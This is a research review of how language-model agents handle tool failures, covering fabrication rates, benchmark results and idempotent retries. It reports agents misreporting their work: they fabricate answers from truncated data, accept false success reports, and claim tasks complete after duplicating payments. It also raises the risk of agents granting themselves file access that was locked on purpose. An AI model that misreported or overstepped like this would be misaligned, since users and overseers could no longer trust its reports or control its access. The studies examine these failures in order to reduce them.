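| Not found | never | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Database locked | half the time | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

Every agent fabricated most often under the partial-data fault. Even DeepSeek fabricated in 27.2% of these runs. The pooled rate of 38.3% probably understates the problem, because the fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs in which it fired. If nearly all the fabrications came from the other 223 runs, agents fabricated in about 56% of the runs in which they received damaged data.

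Kaynar and colleagues tested whether the content of the tool's reply caused the fabrication by keeping the faulty call the same and changing only the reply. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when they received misleading partial data, 19.8% when they received a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when the tool refused. DeepSeek never fabricated after a refusal but did so in 25% of runs with partial data. The content made little difference for the smaller Llama (37% against 33%).

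The researchers also counted how often agents repeated a call that had visibly failed, using only faults that no retry could clear.

| Retries | Runs | Correct | Fabrication | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 1,322 | 45.1% | 20.7% | 34.3% |
| 2 | 84 | 19.0% | 11.9% | 69.0% |
| 3 or more | 129 | 10.9% | 7.0% | 82.2% |

This counts against the idea that agents invent answers because many attempts have failed, but it doesn't show that retrying prevents fabrication. A call that returns damaged data counts as successful, so runs with partial data fall mostly into the top row, and these are the runs in which agents fabricate most. Kaynar and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 609 runs with partial or malformed data. In 554 of them, the agent repeated the faulty call at most once. They call this "silent ingestion", meaning that the agent accepts faulty data when it first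 arrives and bases its answer on that data.

They also conclude that how an agent fails depends more on the fault than on the model. The type of fault explained 6.1% of the variance in fabrication and the model explained 3.8%, so most of the variance came from neither. Both shares would probably change with a different selection of faults or models.

### What separates DeepSeek from Llama

DeepSeek's lead doesn't show that reasoning training helps, because the four models also differ in developer, size and age. The two Llama models are a better test of size, since they come from the same generation of one family. The larger one was correct 14 percentage points more often and fabricated 7 points less often. But both rates are shares of all faulted runs, so some of the 14 points may reflect general ability rather than better recovery.

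The gap between DeepSeek and Llama widened when agents could repair their own access to files. The software in the main experiment blocked this repair. RetryRealistic instead enforces file permissions through the operating system, so an agent can restore its access with the right command. When Kaynar and colleagues allowed this on 24 tasks, DeepSeek's share of correct answers after a refused permission rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama's rose from 0% to 4.2%.

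To make this repair, an agent has to connect the error message with the file's settings, change them and read the file again. DeepSeek could do this and the small Llama almost never did, but the comparison has the same confounds as before. Recovery rates also depend heavily on what the environment permits, since DeepSeek's 9.7% and 81.9% come from the same tasks. A higher rate isn't always better here, because in a real organisation someone may have locked the file on purpose, and it would then be worse for an agent to grant itself access than to fail.

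### Taking away written reasoning

Kaynar and colleagues then ran the main experiment again with agents that wrote no reasoning before their actions.

| | With written reasoning | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45.6% | 45.5% |
| Fabrication | 17.3% | 25.6% |
| Honest failure | 37.1% | 28.9% |

Without written reasoning, the agents succeeded about as often as before, but about 8% of all runs moved from honest failure to fabrication. Fabrication rose for every model and every fault, including from 38% to 52% for partial data and from 16% to 28% for malformed output. This is likely because an agent that has written "this result looks incomplete" still has that doubt in its record when it writes the answer.

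This experiment shows that writing some reasoning helps any of these agents be honest about a failure, including the Llama models, which have no reasoning training. It doesn't test the effect of reasoning training, because a model keeps that training even when it writes no reasoning.

### Thinking on and off

Kraishan tested his pairs of reasoning and non-reasoning models on 24 tasks in simulated environments, such as a file system, a trading platform and a travel-booking service. A tool timed out, disappeared, rejected a renamed parameter or returned a wrong value. The reasoning versions could think for up to 2,048 tokens. The first figure in each cell is for the reasoning version.

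| Pair | Noticed the fault | Changed the next action | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, thinking on / off | 82.0% / 88.2% | 75.2% / 70.8% | 66.5% / 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 / DeepSeek-V3 | 78.6% / 82.5% | 74.6% / 65.9% | 38.9% / 42.1% |
| Qwen3 thinking / instruct | 67.5% / 84.0% | 92.6% / 74.8% | 44.2% / 46.6% |

The Claude row is a direct test of thinking mode. With thinking on, Haiku recovered 1.9 points less often (95% confidence interval −9.0 to +4.9). Over all three pairs, reasoning versions recovered 2.4 points less often (interval −9.3 to +4.5). These results rule out a large benefit under these conditions but not a small one.

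The recovery measure is also noisy. It checks whether a run agrees with one of the model's own clean runs, but two clean runs of the same task agreed only 63.3% of the time, and 41.7% of the time for DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 and the Qwen3 thinking model. The low recovery rates in the DeepSeek and Qwen rows are therefore close to what these models would score with no fault.

Surprisingly, reasoning versions noticed faults 9.3 points less often overall. The difference is clear for Qwen, but for Claude it depends on the choice of statistical model, and for DeepSeek it could be chance. DeepSeek-R1 also sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so the software never ran them. An agent that noticed a fault but didn't mention it also counts as missing it. If reasoning models state doubts in their thinking but not in their messages, these figures underestimate how much they notice.

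The experiments by Kraishan and by Kaynar and colleagues removed different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Kaynar and colleagues removed all text between tool calls, and their agents fabricated more without it. Kraishan's non-reasoning agents could still write such text, and Kraishan found no gain from adding a thinking phase. How often agents finished the task hardly changed in either study. Kraishan measured recovery only by the state of the environment, so a drop in fabricated reports would not show up.

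A larger thinking budget does not seem to make up for missing information. In *Outcome Monitors*, a detector added a notice to tool results after a silent failure. The notice raised completion by an estimated 10 to 26 points, even in agents that had 8,192 tokens for thinking and instructions to inspect unexpected tool outputs. The study did not test agents with thinking off, so it doesn't measure how much thinking helped.

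Thinking models also perform considerably worse when tools become unreliable. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) scores 24 models with and without noise in their tools' outputs. In one domain, Qwen3-max with thinking dropped from 0.87 to 0.56 and o3 from 0.70 to 0.57.

The most direct experiments on reasoning training itself, as opposed to thinking mode, are in *The Reasoning Trap* (2025). It measures a different failure, tool hallucination, in which a model calls a tool that doesn't exist or doesn't fit the task. Tool hallucination became more common after reinforcement learning, whether on tool tasks or on mathematics problems that involved no tools. It was also more common in models trained on other models' reasoning and in models with thinking switched on. An agent that has lost a tool needs to recognise which tools remain, so reasoning training could make this kind of fault harder to handle, but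 the experiments did not measure recovery.

### Nine models in ToolMaze

Kaynar and colleagues compare only a few models, as does Kraishan. Zhu and colleagues tested nine models on ToolMaze, which has 400 tasks that use simulated tools for work such as booking travel, managing a portfolio or controlling devices at home. A quarter of the tasks can be completed only through a single chain of calls. The rest offer alternative tools or sequences of tools for some steps. Each task runs once without a fault and once with each of four kinds of fault, which are either explicit or silent and either transient or permanent. Every model gets the same faulty response on the same task.

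ToolMaze's recovery rate covers only runs that met the fault. For the recovery cost, let c be the number of tool calls from the first faulty response to the end, c* the fewest that would have been enough, and S equal 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed. The cost of a run is then

cost = 1 − S × c* / max(c, c*)

ToolMaze averages this cost over all runs, counting it as 0 for any run that never encountered the fault. An agent that breaks down before it reaches the faulty tool therefore looks efficient. On single-chain tasks with silent, permanent faults, the published figures imply that Claude Sonnet 4.6 encountered the fault in 95 of 100 runs, but the largest Qwen model did in only 80 of 100.

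This distorts the benchmark's overall ranking, which combines task success, recovery rate and cost. With ordinary instructions, the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 scores 31.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 27.4, although Claude completed 77.0% of tasks when there were no faults and Qwen completed 41.5%. The recovery rate and the success rate without faults are more informative than the combined score.

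Recovery depended heavily on the kind of fault. These are averages over the nine models, with instructions that warned of failures:

| | Transient | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit fault | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Silent fault | 27.7% | 17.6% |

The lack of an error message lowered the recovery rate by 53.8 points for transient faults and 20.5 points for permanent ones. Zhu and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to a floor effect. Agents already handled permanent faults badly even with an error message, so the rate had less room to fall.

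### Does recovery grow more slowly with size?

Zhu and colleagues plotted clean success and recovery against total parameters for the six openly available models. Their fitted lines rise by 17.85 points for clean success and 4.88 points for recovery with every tenfold increase in parameters, a ratio of 3.66. They conclude that fault tolerance is a separate ability that does not come automatically with scale.

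The individual results support this less than the ratio suggests. The table shows each model's recovery rate, averaged over the four kinds of fault. Each model has two clean scores because the study reports one alongside each set of instructions used in the faulted runs.

| Model | Clean success | Recovery, standard instructions | Recovery, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.3%, 44.5% | 28.7% | 35.3% |
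| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 41.5%, 38.0% | 29.5% | 32.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 42.0%, 44.5% | 29.6% | 35.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.5%, 55.5% | 23.3% | 26.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.8%, 74.8% | 30.4% | 37.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.8%, 68.0% | 36.7% | 47.3% |

The larger of the two Qwen3.5 models has about 11 times as many parameters as the smaller, and both come from the same generation. The fitted lines predict that the larger model's clean success rate should be 18.8 points higher and its recovery rate 5.1 points higher. With standard instructions, the differences were 0.5 and 0.1 points. With the warning, the differences were 6.5 and 3.2 points, but part of the 6.5 is probably noise, because the smaller model's clean score differs by 3.5 points between the two sets of runs. Most of the rise in clean success must therefore come from differences between developers, who also differ in their training data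 and in how much practice with tools they give their models.

Total parameters may also be the wrong measure of size. Qwen3.6-27B has the fewest parameters of the three models but uses the most for each piece of text. It uses all 27 billion, while the 397-billion-parameter model uses about 17 billion and the 35-billion-parameter model about 3 billion. Qwen3.6-27B did about as well as the 397-billion-parameter model on every measure in the table, though it belongs to a slightly newer generation.

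With six models, one outlier can also considerably change the slope of a fitted line. MiniMax-M2.7 completed more clean tasks than any of the Qwen models but had the lowest recovery rate of all six.

Even with more models, the two slopes would be hard to compare, because a one-point gain in clean success does not reflect the same improvement in a model's judgement as a one-point gain in recovery. A ToolMaze task takes 5 to 15 calls, and a clean success requires all of them to go well. On a six-call task, by the formula of Sinha and colleagues, raising step accuracy from 86% to 94% raises the success rate from 40% to 69%. A recovery usually depends on one or two decisions, so the same improvement in judgement would raise the recovery rate less.

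The recovery rate also averages faults models nearly always handle with faults they hardly ever handle. With the warning, the 35-billion-parameter Qwen recovered from 80.9% of explicit, transient faults and DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 90.4%. DeepSeek failed half as often, but this adds only 2.4 points to its average recovery rate. DeepSeek recovered from silent, permanent faults more than twice as often as Qwen, 22.0% against 8.4%, which adds 3.4 points.

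The MiniMax results show that a model's ability to complete clean tasks doesn't always match its ability to recover from faults. The results overall don't establish how fast either ability grows with model size.

Iannillo and colleagues ran a more controlled test, comparing the 20-billion- and 120-billion-parameter versions of gpt-oss. Both models attempted 25 tasks in each of three agent frameworks, which are the software that runs the loop of tool calls. The mix of faults followed the problems that users had reported for 1,774 open-source tool servers, so 91% of the faults were permanent. This made the test harsh, and the researchers describe it as a stress profile.

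Faults lowered the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The larger model kept about the same share of its fault-free score as the smaller one, with an estimated difference of −0.009 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to 0.37). Agents kept about 40% of their scores on average, so an interval this wide is compatible with a substantial effect of model size in either direction.

The larger model also finished fewer runs under faults (91.1% against 95.6%), but this is weak evidence about recovery. It finished slightly fewer runs without faults too, and almost all the unfinished runs under faults had hit a 3,000-second time limit. The models ran on consumer Apple computers, where a larger model may be slower. The larger model also encountered more faults per run (4.6 against 3.9). When it finished under faults, its answers scored somewhat higher (3.68 against 3.26).

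The framework may matter more than which of these two models an agent uses. Under faults, agents in LangChain lost 0.8 to 0.9 fewer points out of 10 than agents in the other two frameworks. Iannillo and colleagues treat this as suggestive because one of the differences fell just short of statistical significance and the frameworks exposed agents to different numbers of faults.

### A warning that tools can fail

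In ToolMaze, a few extra lines of instructions made a larger difference than model size. Zhu and colleagues tested every model with standard instructions and with a version that included a warning. In the warning, they told the agent that tools may fail or return unexpected data, and asked it to consider whether each result had the expected fields and reasonable values. They also mentioned that other combinations of tools might work, and told the agent to stop and report if a step was impossible. The table shows how often seven of the models completed tasks that had silent faults, without and with the warning.

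| Model | Silent, transient | Silent, permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.75% → 43.25% | 9.00% → 34.00% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.75% → 27.75% | 6.00% → 25.25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12.00% → 25.50% | 9.75% → 19.75% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.00% → 14.75% | 8.50% → 17.00% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 3.25% → 9.50% | 2.25% → 6.00% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 6.25% → 7.50% | 4.50% → 5.00% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 9.50% → 9.25% | 7.25% → 9.00% |

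Gemini completed more than six times as many tasks with silent, transient faults once it had the warning. Its weights were the same, and the warning didn't tell it which result was wrong or whether any was. Gemini must therefore have already been able to recognise many of the bad values. Similarly, models in Tsui's experiments corrected errors in their own reasoning after the word "Wait", an equally uninformative cue.

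Another possible explanation for the gains on permanent faults is that agents that kept going were following their instructions. ToolMaze counts a justified stop as a success when a task has no other route, but the standard instructions never mention stopping and tell the agent to complete every part of the task. Gemini's success on single-chain tasks with explicit, permanent faults rose from 9% to 60% with the warning, even though the agent received an error message about the fault in both conditions. This problem doesn't arise with silent, transient faults, because a retry clears them.

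The warning also helped with explicit, transient faults, which any agent should notice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 49.0% of tasks with these faults under the standard instructions and 75.5% with the warning, close to its 77.0% success rate without faults. So the model was able to retry failed calls but often didn't unless warned.

Weaker models gained little, so the warning seems to bring out an ability that only some models have. Among the Qwen models, the 397-billion-parameter version gained 6.25 points on silent, transient faults, while the 35-billion-parameter version gained 1.25. But Qwen3.6-27B gained 6.5 points, so total size again doesn't explain the difference.

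According to the study, agents received the warning only in runs with faults, so the experiment can't show how often it would make them doubt a correct result. Even with the warning, Gemini's success rate with silent, transient faults remained more than 25 points below its success rate in runs without faults.

Similar instructions had no such effect in other studies. Kraishan asked Claude Haiku 4.5, with and without thinking, to check after every call whether the result was what it expected. The agents noticed 60.6% of wrong values without this instruction and 59.6% with it. Kaynar and colleagues told their agents to report unavailable data and never to state a value that no tool had returned. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, and from 15% to 6% after a refused permission, but rose from 38% to 40% with partial data.

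The type of error probably explains much of the difference. Zhu and colleagues had a language model generate the false results in ToolMaze and required that common sense or basic logic be enough to detect them, as with a negative price or a total of 10 items above a list of two. Kraishan changed numbers by 20% to 60%, which often leaves a plausible value, and half of a sales table can look like a complete one. An agent that inspects such a result closely may still find nothing wrong, because the evidence of the error is outside the result.

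Agents do better when something outside the model supplies that evidence. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) compares two kinds of help for agents with unreliable tools. Extra rounds of inference without information about the fault raised accuracy by 3.5 to 11.5 points. After a failure, telling the agent what was wrong with its tools produced accuracy 24 to 32 points higher than the extra rounds did. In *Bench2Robust* (2026), adding structured information about recovery to the agent's context improved robustness by 16.8 points on a set of retail tasks. These agents already had much of the ability to handle a fault once they knew about it.

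Kaynar and colleagues added an automatic monitor to detect errors that the agents missed. It combined a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with code that compared the agent's answer with the data its tools had returned. Correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. With the monitor, the 8-billion-parameter Llama went from 19% to 39% correct, more than the 70-billion-parameter Llama achieved without it. When tools returned only part of the data, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The monitor began supervising an agent's steps only after an error had appeared, and it never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with this fault. The code could not help much either, because a total computed from half of the rows is consistent with the rows the agent received.

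## Which failures do current models still miss?

Recent models handle most failures that produce an error message, but they often accept wrong results that don't. They also repeat payments and other actions when a request that seemed to fail is still being processed. Sometimes the agent ignored evidence of the problem. In other cases it never looked, or the service gave it no way to find out.

### Timeouts and stale data

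*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) records an agent's run and then repeats it with one tool response changed. Its suite has ten scenarios for each of twelve fault types. Four types are execution faults, such as timeouts and refused permissions, four are data-quality faults (outdated, contradictory, irrelevant or empty results), and the other four are security attacks. An agent can pass without completing the task, but it has to acknowledge an execution fault without inventing a result, or point out what is wrong with the data.

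| Model | Execution faults passed | Data-quality faults passed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39 of 40 | 29 of 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (in each of two setups) | 40 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26 of 40 | 13 of 40 |

In one scenario, the user asks for India's current population and the tool returns the 2011 census figure along with its year. Llama and both Gemini agents presented that figure, 1.21 billion, as current. DeepSeek identified the figure as from 2011 and added a 2024 estimate of about 1.43 billion. But DeepSeek, the only recent model of the four, still failed half of the ten scenarios with outdated data.

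Mazumder and Lia also gave the Llama agent software that automatically repeats failed calls. The agent then passed all ten timeout scenarios, up from three, but its score on outdated data fell from four to three. A call that returns an outdated value doesn't count as failed, so the software didn't repeat it.

Kraishan found a similar gap in the six models he tested, which treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials but a plausible wrong value as a problem in 58.8%. Even the second figure overstates how well they detect errors, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong. ToolMaze's gap between explicit and silent faults is consistent with these results, as are the fabrications that Kaynar and colleagues found after truncated data.

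### Did the agent have evidence against the false fact?

An agent that repeats a false claim has ignored evidence only if it saw evidence against the claim. Otherwise, it may have failed to check. *SSCBench* is designed to tell these cases apart.

Researchers planted false facts in customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. They used only cases where they could show that the agent's normal tools could produce contradicting evidence before the agent needed the fact, so every fault was detectable in principle. They tested DeepSeek's Flash and V4 Pro with thinking off, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model faced faults only in tasks it had already solved without them.

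There were four kinds of false fact:

- A reservation shows a return date before the outbound flight. The outbound date is in the same reply.
- A reservation shows the wrong type of payment, next to an identifier that belongs to the right one.
- An order shows the wrong version of a product. The product record contradicts it once the agent has matched the record to the order.
- The tool reports a successful change to a reservation but never makes it. Reading the reservation again exposes the error.

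The table shows how often agents adopted the false fact, meaning they acted on it or stated it as true. Evidence counts as early if it reached the agent before the agent first used the affected fact.

| False fact | Adopted with early evidence | Adopted with late or no evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Return date | 149 of 149 | no such runs |
| Payment type | 89 of 150 | no such runs |
| Product version | 15 of 25 | 32 of 33 |
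| Change that never happened | 17 of 57 | 84 of 84 |

The clearest failure is in checking return dates. In every run, the agents received the departure and return dates together and accepted a trip that ended before it began. They needed no further tool call to catch the error, but they had to compare the dates without being instructed to.

In the case of the change that never happened, agents accepted the false report in 101 of 141 runs (72%), mostly because they didn't check before they told the customer that the change had gone through. They never saw the evidence against the report in 57 of those 101 runs, and they saw it too late in another 27. The 72% therefore doesn't measure how often agents disregard evidence.

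The models differed widely in whether they reread the reservation before relying on the false report. GPT-5.6 Luna reread it in time in all 29 of its runs and adopted the report once. DeepSeek V4 Pro never saw the contradicting record in 30 runs and adopted the report every time. GPT-5.6 Terra usually checked, but in 20 of 25 runs it did so only after relying on the report. The difference between the table's two columns therefore partly reflects which models are in each. DeepSeek's Flash model accounts for at least 13 of the 17 runs in which a model adopted the report despite early evidence against it.

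A paired experiment gives better evidence that checking matters. He and colleagues removed a cue that encouraged four of the models to reread the reservation. Runs with early evidence fell from 54 to 0 out of 115, and adoptions rose from 76 to 115. The cue might have affected the agents in other ways, so He and colleagues do not claim that the missing evidence alone caused the rise.

When evidence against the false report arrived after the agent had relied on it, the agent stopped endorsing the report by the end in 26 of 27 runs. But when the agent adopted the report despite early evidence against it, it still endorsed the report at the end in 14 of 17 runs. An agent that fails to act on evidence when it first reads it seems unlikely to go back to it.

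### Errors that only extra queries reveal

Some faults cause no contradiction within any single record. Suppose a catalogue holds 120 human tissue samples, 30 of them from the liver. An agent queries the number of human liver samples but gets the tissue filter's name slightly wrong. The service ignores the filter and returns 120 with a success status code. Repeating the query returns the same number.

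Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, detect such faults with an identity that holds whenever a service applies its filters correctly:

N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

Here N is the number of records that match a condition. In the example, the correct counts are 30 liver samples and 90 others, which add up to 120. The faulty service ignores the filter and returns 120 for both queries, so the counts add up to 240 instead. An agent could run this test itself with two more queries.

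Dip and colleagues sent requests containing plausible mistakes to 15 public research services, and 11 silently ignored or altered part of at least one request. One misnamed filter produced a count 691 times too large.

They then tested agents on a simulated catalogue of 400 records. The table shows how often agents reported a wrong count under silent faults, without help and with three kinds of help. An answer of "unknown" is not scored as wrong.

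| Model | No help | Warning that the count failed the test | Warning, and permission to answer "unknown" | Instruction to run the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven open models (average) | 74.0% | 70.1% | 18.2% | 56.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.4% | 11.3% | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.3% | 53.9% | 35.9% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.0% | 63.2% | 45.1% | 6.9% |

Of these models, GPT-5.6 Sol did best when the catalogue worked, with 98.6% of its answers correct, but worst when the catalogue silently failed. The instruction to run the test nearly eliminated wrong answers from the three GPT-5.6 models, but it also reduced their accuracy on fault-free tasks from 92.1% to 20.4%. Dip and colleagues suggest that the models mostly refused to answer. If so, they became more cautious without getting better at telling good counts from bad ones. Outsiders can't examine what the models did in the GPT-5.6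 runs, which took place on a company's internal platform whose policy keeps the logs private.

Even this test misses some faults. Dip and colleagues added six new fault types after finishing the method. One made the service match word stems instead of whole words, which gave wrong counts in 32 of 36 tasks. The test never detected this fault because the wrong counts still added up. An agent with no other source could not have found the error either, so a wrong answer is little evidence of how well it recovers.

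### When software flags the result

The open models mostly reported the wrong number even though the warnings in the table gave evidence against it. After warnings from an earlier version of the test, they gave the flagged count in 64.4% of runs. The warnings did lower their stated confidence, from 1.00 on fault-free runs to 0.43. Permission to answer "unknown" helped far more than the warning alone, which suggests that many agents treated the count as doubtful but gave a number because the task seemed to require one.

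*Outcome Monitors* offers agents other tools instead of permission to give up. Its detector learns rules from fault-free runs, such as that a price is always positive. When a result breaks a rule, the software keeps the result and adds a notice naming the broken rule and listing other tools the agent could try. With extended reasoning switched off, four models attempted 80 of ToolMaze's harder tasks with silent faults.

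| Model | Completed without the notice | Completed with the notice |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 14 of 80 | 27 of 80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13 of 80 | 23 of 80 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 3 of 80 | 15 of 80 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 5 of 80 | 25 of 80 |
| Total | 35 of 320 | 90 of 320 |

In a follow-up with the DeepSeek models, agents that received the notice without the list of tools did no better than agents with no notice. Restoring the list raised completion by 11.4 points. The agents therefore benefited mainly from learning what to do next. More detail about what was wrong made no measurable difference, though the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

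The supplement to *Outcome Monitors* compares the DeepSeek models with thinking on and off. Without the notice, they completed 27 of 160 tasks in each setting. With the notice, they completed 50 with thinking off and 55 with thinking on.

In a test with faults modelled on production incidents, the detector caught 25 of the 30 faults that broke a rule about structured values, but only 6 of the 27 hidden in plausible text.

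### A payment that may have gone through

An error message can also leave it unclear whether an action took effect. After a timeout like the one in *UndoBench*'s subscription example, the agent can't tell whether the service took the payment or never received the request.

If the action is idempotent, meaning that repeating it has no further effect, the agent can try again. Setting an alarm for seven o'clock is idempotent, but sending someone $200 is not. Some services make payments safe to retry by letting the agent attach a unique code, called an idempotency key, to its request. The service makes at most one payment per key, so a retry with the same key can't take the money twice.

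*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes two runs in which an agent had to pay several coworkers. In both, the first payment went through but returned an error. In one run, the agent looked up its past payments before continuing. In the other, it sent the payments again. The extra $200 emptied the user's balance, and the agent charged the last payment to the user's card.

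Checking the record before retrying an action works if the record is up to date, but the original request may still be in transit. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine models on simulated services such as billing, email and support tickets, with instructions to perform every action exactly once. The table shows how often agents caused a duplicate. The first group consists of GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, and the second of GPT-5.4 mini and Microsoft's MAI-Code-1.1-Flash. Li reports GPT-4.1 separately because it completed only part of the experiment.

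| What happened to the first request | Six frontier models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| Carried out, but the agent saw a timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
| Carried out, but the agent saw a server error | 8% | 47% |
| Still in progress after the timeout | 56% | about 70% |
| Delivered twice, with no error | 74% | 75% |

After a timeout, the frontier models almost always checked whether the request had gone through before retrying, which is why they did so well in the first row. In the third row, they checked too early. They found nothing and sent the request again, and then the original went through as well.

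Li proves that checking alone cannot solve this problem for an action without a key. The first request may be lost for good or just delayed, and until it arrives, every check gives the same result either way. An agent that always completes the task when the request is lost must resend at some point, so it will also resend when the request is delayed past that point, causing a duplicate. Waiting helps only if the agent knows the longest possible delay. In Li's tests, 123 agents waited at least a minute before resending, and all of them caused a duplicate. Nearly all were checking records that update with a lag, and they allowed for the documented lag but counted it from the error, when the original request had not yet gone through.

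Agents rarely realised what had happened. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, they reported the task as completed.

Idempotency keys helped much more than waiting. When Li changed the services so that every such action accepted a key, four models attached one in 98% of runs with a fault, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. Most of the remaining duplicates came from first attempts sent without a key. Agents may also choose the wrong key on a retry. In *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026), GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in only 10 of 40 decisions when the record described another key as a "candidate recovery key", but in 39 of 40 when the record described it as an "alternative key string". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra reused the valid key every time.

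*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) shows that the software that carries out an agent's actions can avoid repeating an action without being able to tell whether it took effect. Xu replayed 96 recorded model responses through this software and made it fail at chosen moments, so the results don't show what agents would have decided to do. Three simple versions repeated an action in 117 of 200 trials, and the full version in none. Xu then removed the step in which the software checks with the service after a crash to see whether the action took place. The software still repeated no actions, but it couldn't determine the outcome of any of the 100 actions that had taken effect just before a crash.

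Xu's software reported an unfinished action as uncertain instead of sending it again. Li shows that software can resolve this uncertainty by resending the action with the same key until a reply arrives, as long as the service returns the original outcome for a repeated key.

### What the hard cases share

Much of the difference between these results comes from whether the fault is visible, whether the agent can consult a second source, and whether it can safely retry.

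| Situation | Visible fault? | Second source? | Safe retry? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lookup times out | yes | often unnecessary | yes | Four of five agents handled all ten cases properly |
| A payment succeeds but the reply is lost | yes | yes | only with a key | Frontier models duplicated 0.5% |
| A payment is still in progress | yes | not yet | only with a key | Frontier models duplicated 56% |
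| A return date is impossible | no | yes, in the same reply | yes | Agents accepted it in every run |
| A service ignores a filter | no | only through extra queries | yes, but useless | GPT-5.6 models gave 59% to 89% wrong counts |

Stronger models do clearly better when an error prompts them to check and the check gives the right answer. For these faults, Li attributes 53% of the explained variation in duplicates to the model. When an immediate check can't give the right answer, the model's share falls to 8%, and the service's rules, such as whether it accepts keys, account for 81%. But the impossible return dates show that agents can still miss an error when they have the evidence but nothing prompts them to use it.

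An outdated second source can even do harm. In Li's tests, frontier models duplicated 28% to 31% of unprotected actions when they could look up the result, but only 13% when they could not. When they had no way to look it up, they asked a human operator in 87% of cases.

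## Is the recovery checking, or only more attempts?

Reasoning models often recheck their work, but most of these checks leave the answer unchanged. Extra attempts also help only to a limited extent, because a model may find the right answer or tool and still not choose it. Much of the measured gain from reasoning training comes from better first answers, though the model may have corrected errors before giving some of them.

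### What each explanation predicts

Self-verification, exploration and fewer errors can all raise success on ordinary tasks, but they predict different results once an experimenter plants a fault.

| | Self-verification | Exploration | Fewer errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit faults | helps | helps | no help |
| Silent faults | helps if the agent can reach the evidence | helps only by luck | no help |
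| Extra tool calls | few | many | none |
| Fixed budget of calls | most of the gain remains | the gain shrinks | no gain to lose |

When the sales database returns half of its rows, an agent that checks can ask for the row count in one call, but an agent that only explores has no reason to try anything else, because no call has failed. If it also happens to add up an exported copy of the table, it gets two different totals and still needs a way to choose between them.

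The last column concerns only the fault itself. An agent that makes fewer errors will do better on the steps after the fault, so it can complete more faulted tasks without being better at recovery.

### How often a second look changes the answer

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what reasoning models do after reaching an answer. The study collected 3,427 solutions to maths problems from each of eight models, ranging from 7 to 685 billion parameters. Another language model marked every line that gave a possible final answer, and the study counted the text between one such answer and the next as a reflection.

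More than 90% of reflections repeated the previous answer, whether it was right or wrong. Usually less than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Models generated 16.8% to 47.8% of their tokens after the first answer, and those tokens raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

The 2% figure understates how often reflection corrects a wrong answer, because most first answers were already right. Qwen3-8B averaged 84.7% on the five benchmarks with full reasoning, and 80.9% when software stopped its reasoning at the first detected answer. By that comparison, reflection added 3.8 points, about a fifth of the 19.1 points the model would otherwise have lost.

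Kang and colleagues also compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. First-answer accuracy rose by 7.7 points in the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.6 points in the 32-billion-parameter model, but the contribution of reflection grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points, respectively. Fine-tuning on examples of successful correction did not help. A wrong answer led directly to a right one only 4% to 6% of the time, whether none or all of the training solutions contained a successful correction.

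These results fit the third explanation best, but they don't rule out checking, because a first answer counts as right even if the model corrected an error before giving it. The problems also involved no tools or planted faults.

### Doubts about the "aha moment"

The belief that reasoning training teaches self-correction comes largely from the "aha moment" reported in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, when the model stopped partway through a solution to re-evaluate it. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) looked for such moments while training Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with the same kind of reinforcement learning. They collected more than a million solutions to maths problems, cryptic crosswords and sliding-block puzzles, and used GPT-4o to judge whether the model had changed strategy partway through each one.

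d'Aliberti and Ribeiro found that models changed their approach partway through about 6.3% of solutions. These shifts did not become more frequent with training, and solutions with one were usually less accurate. The researchers conclude that the shifts are symptoms of unstable reasoning rather than a form of self-correction.

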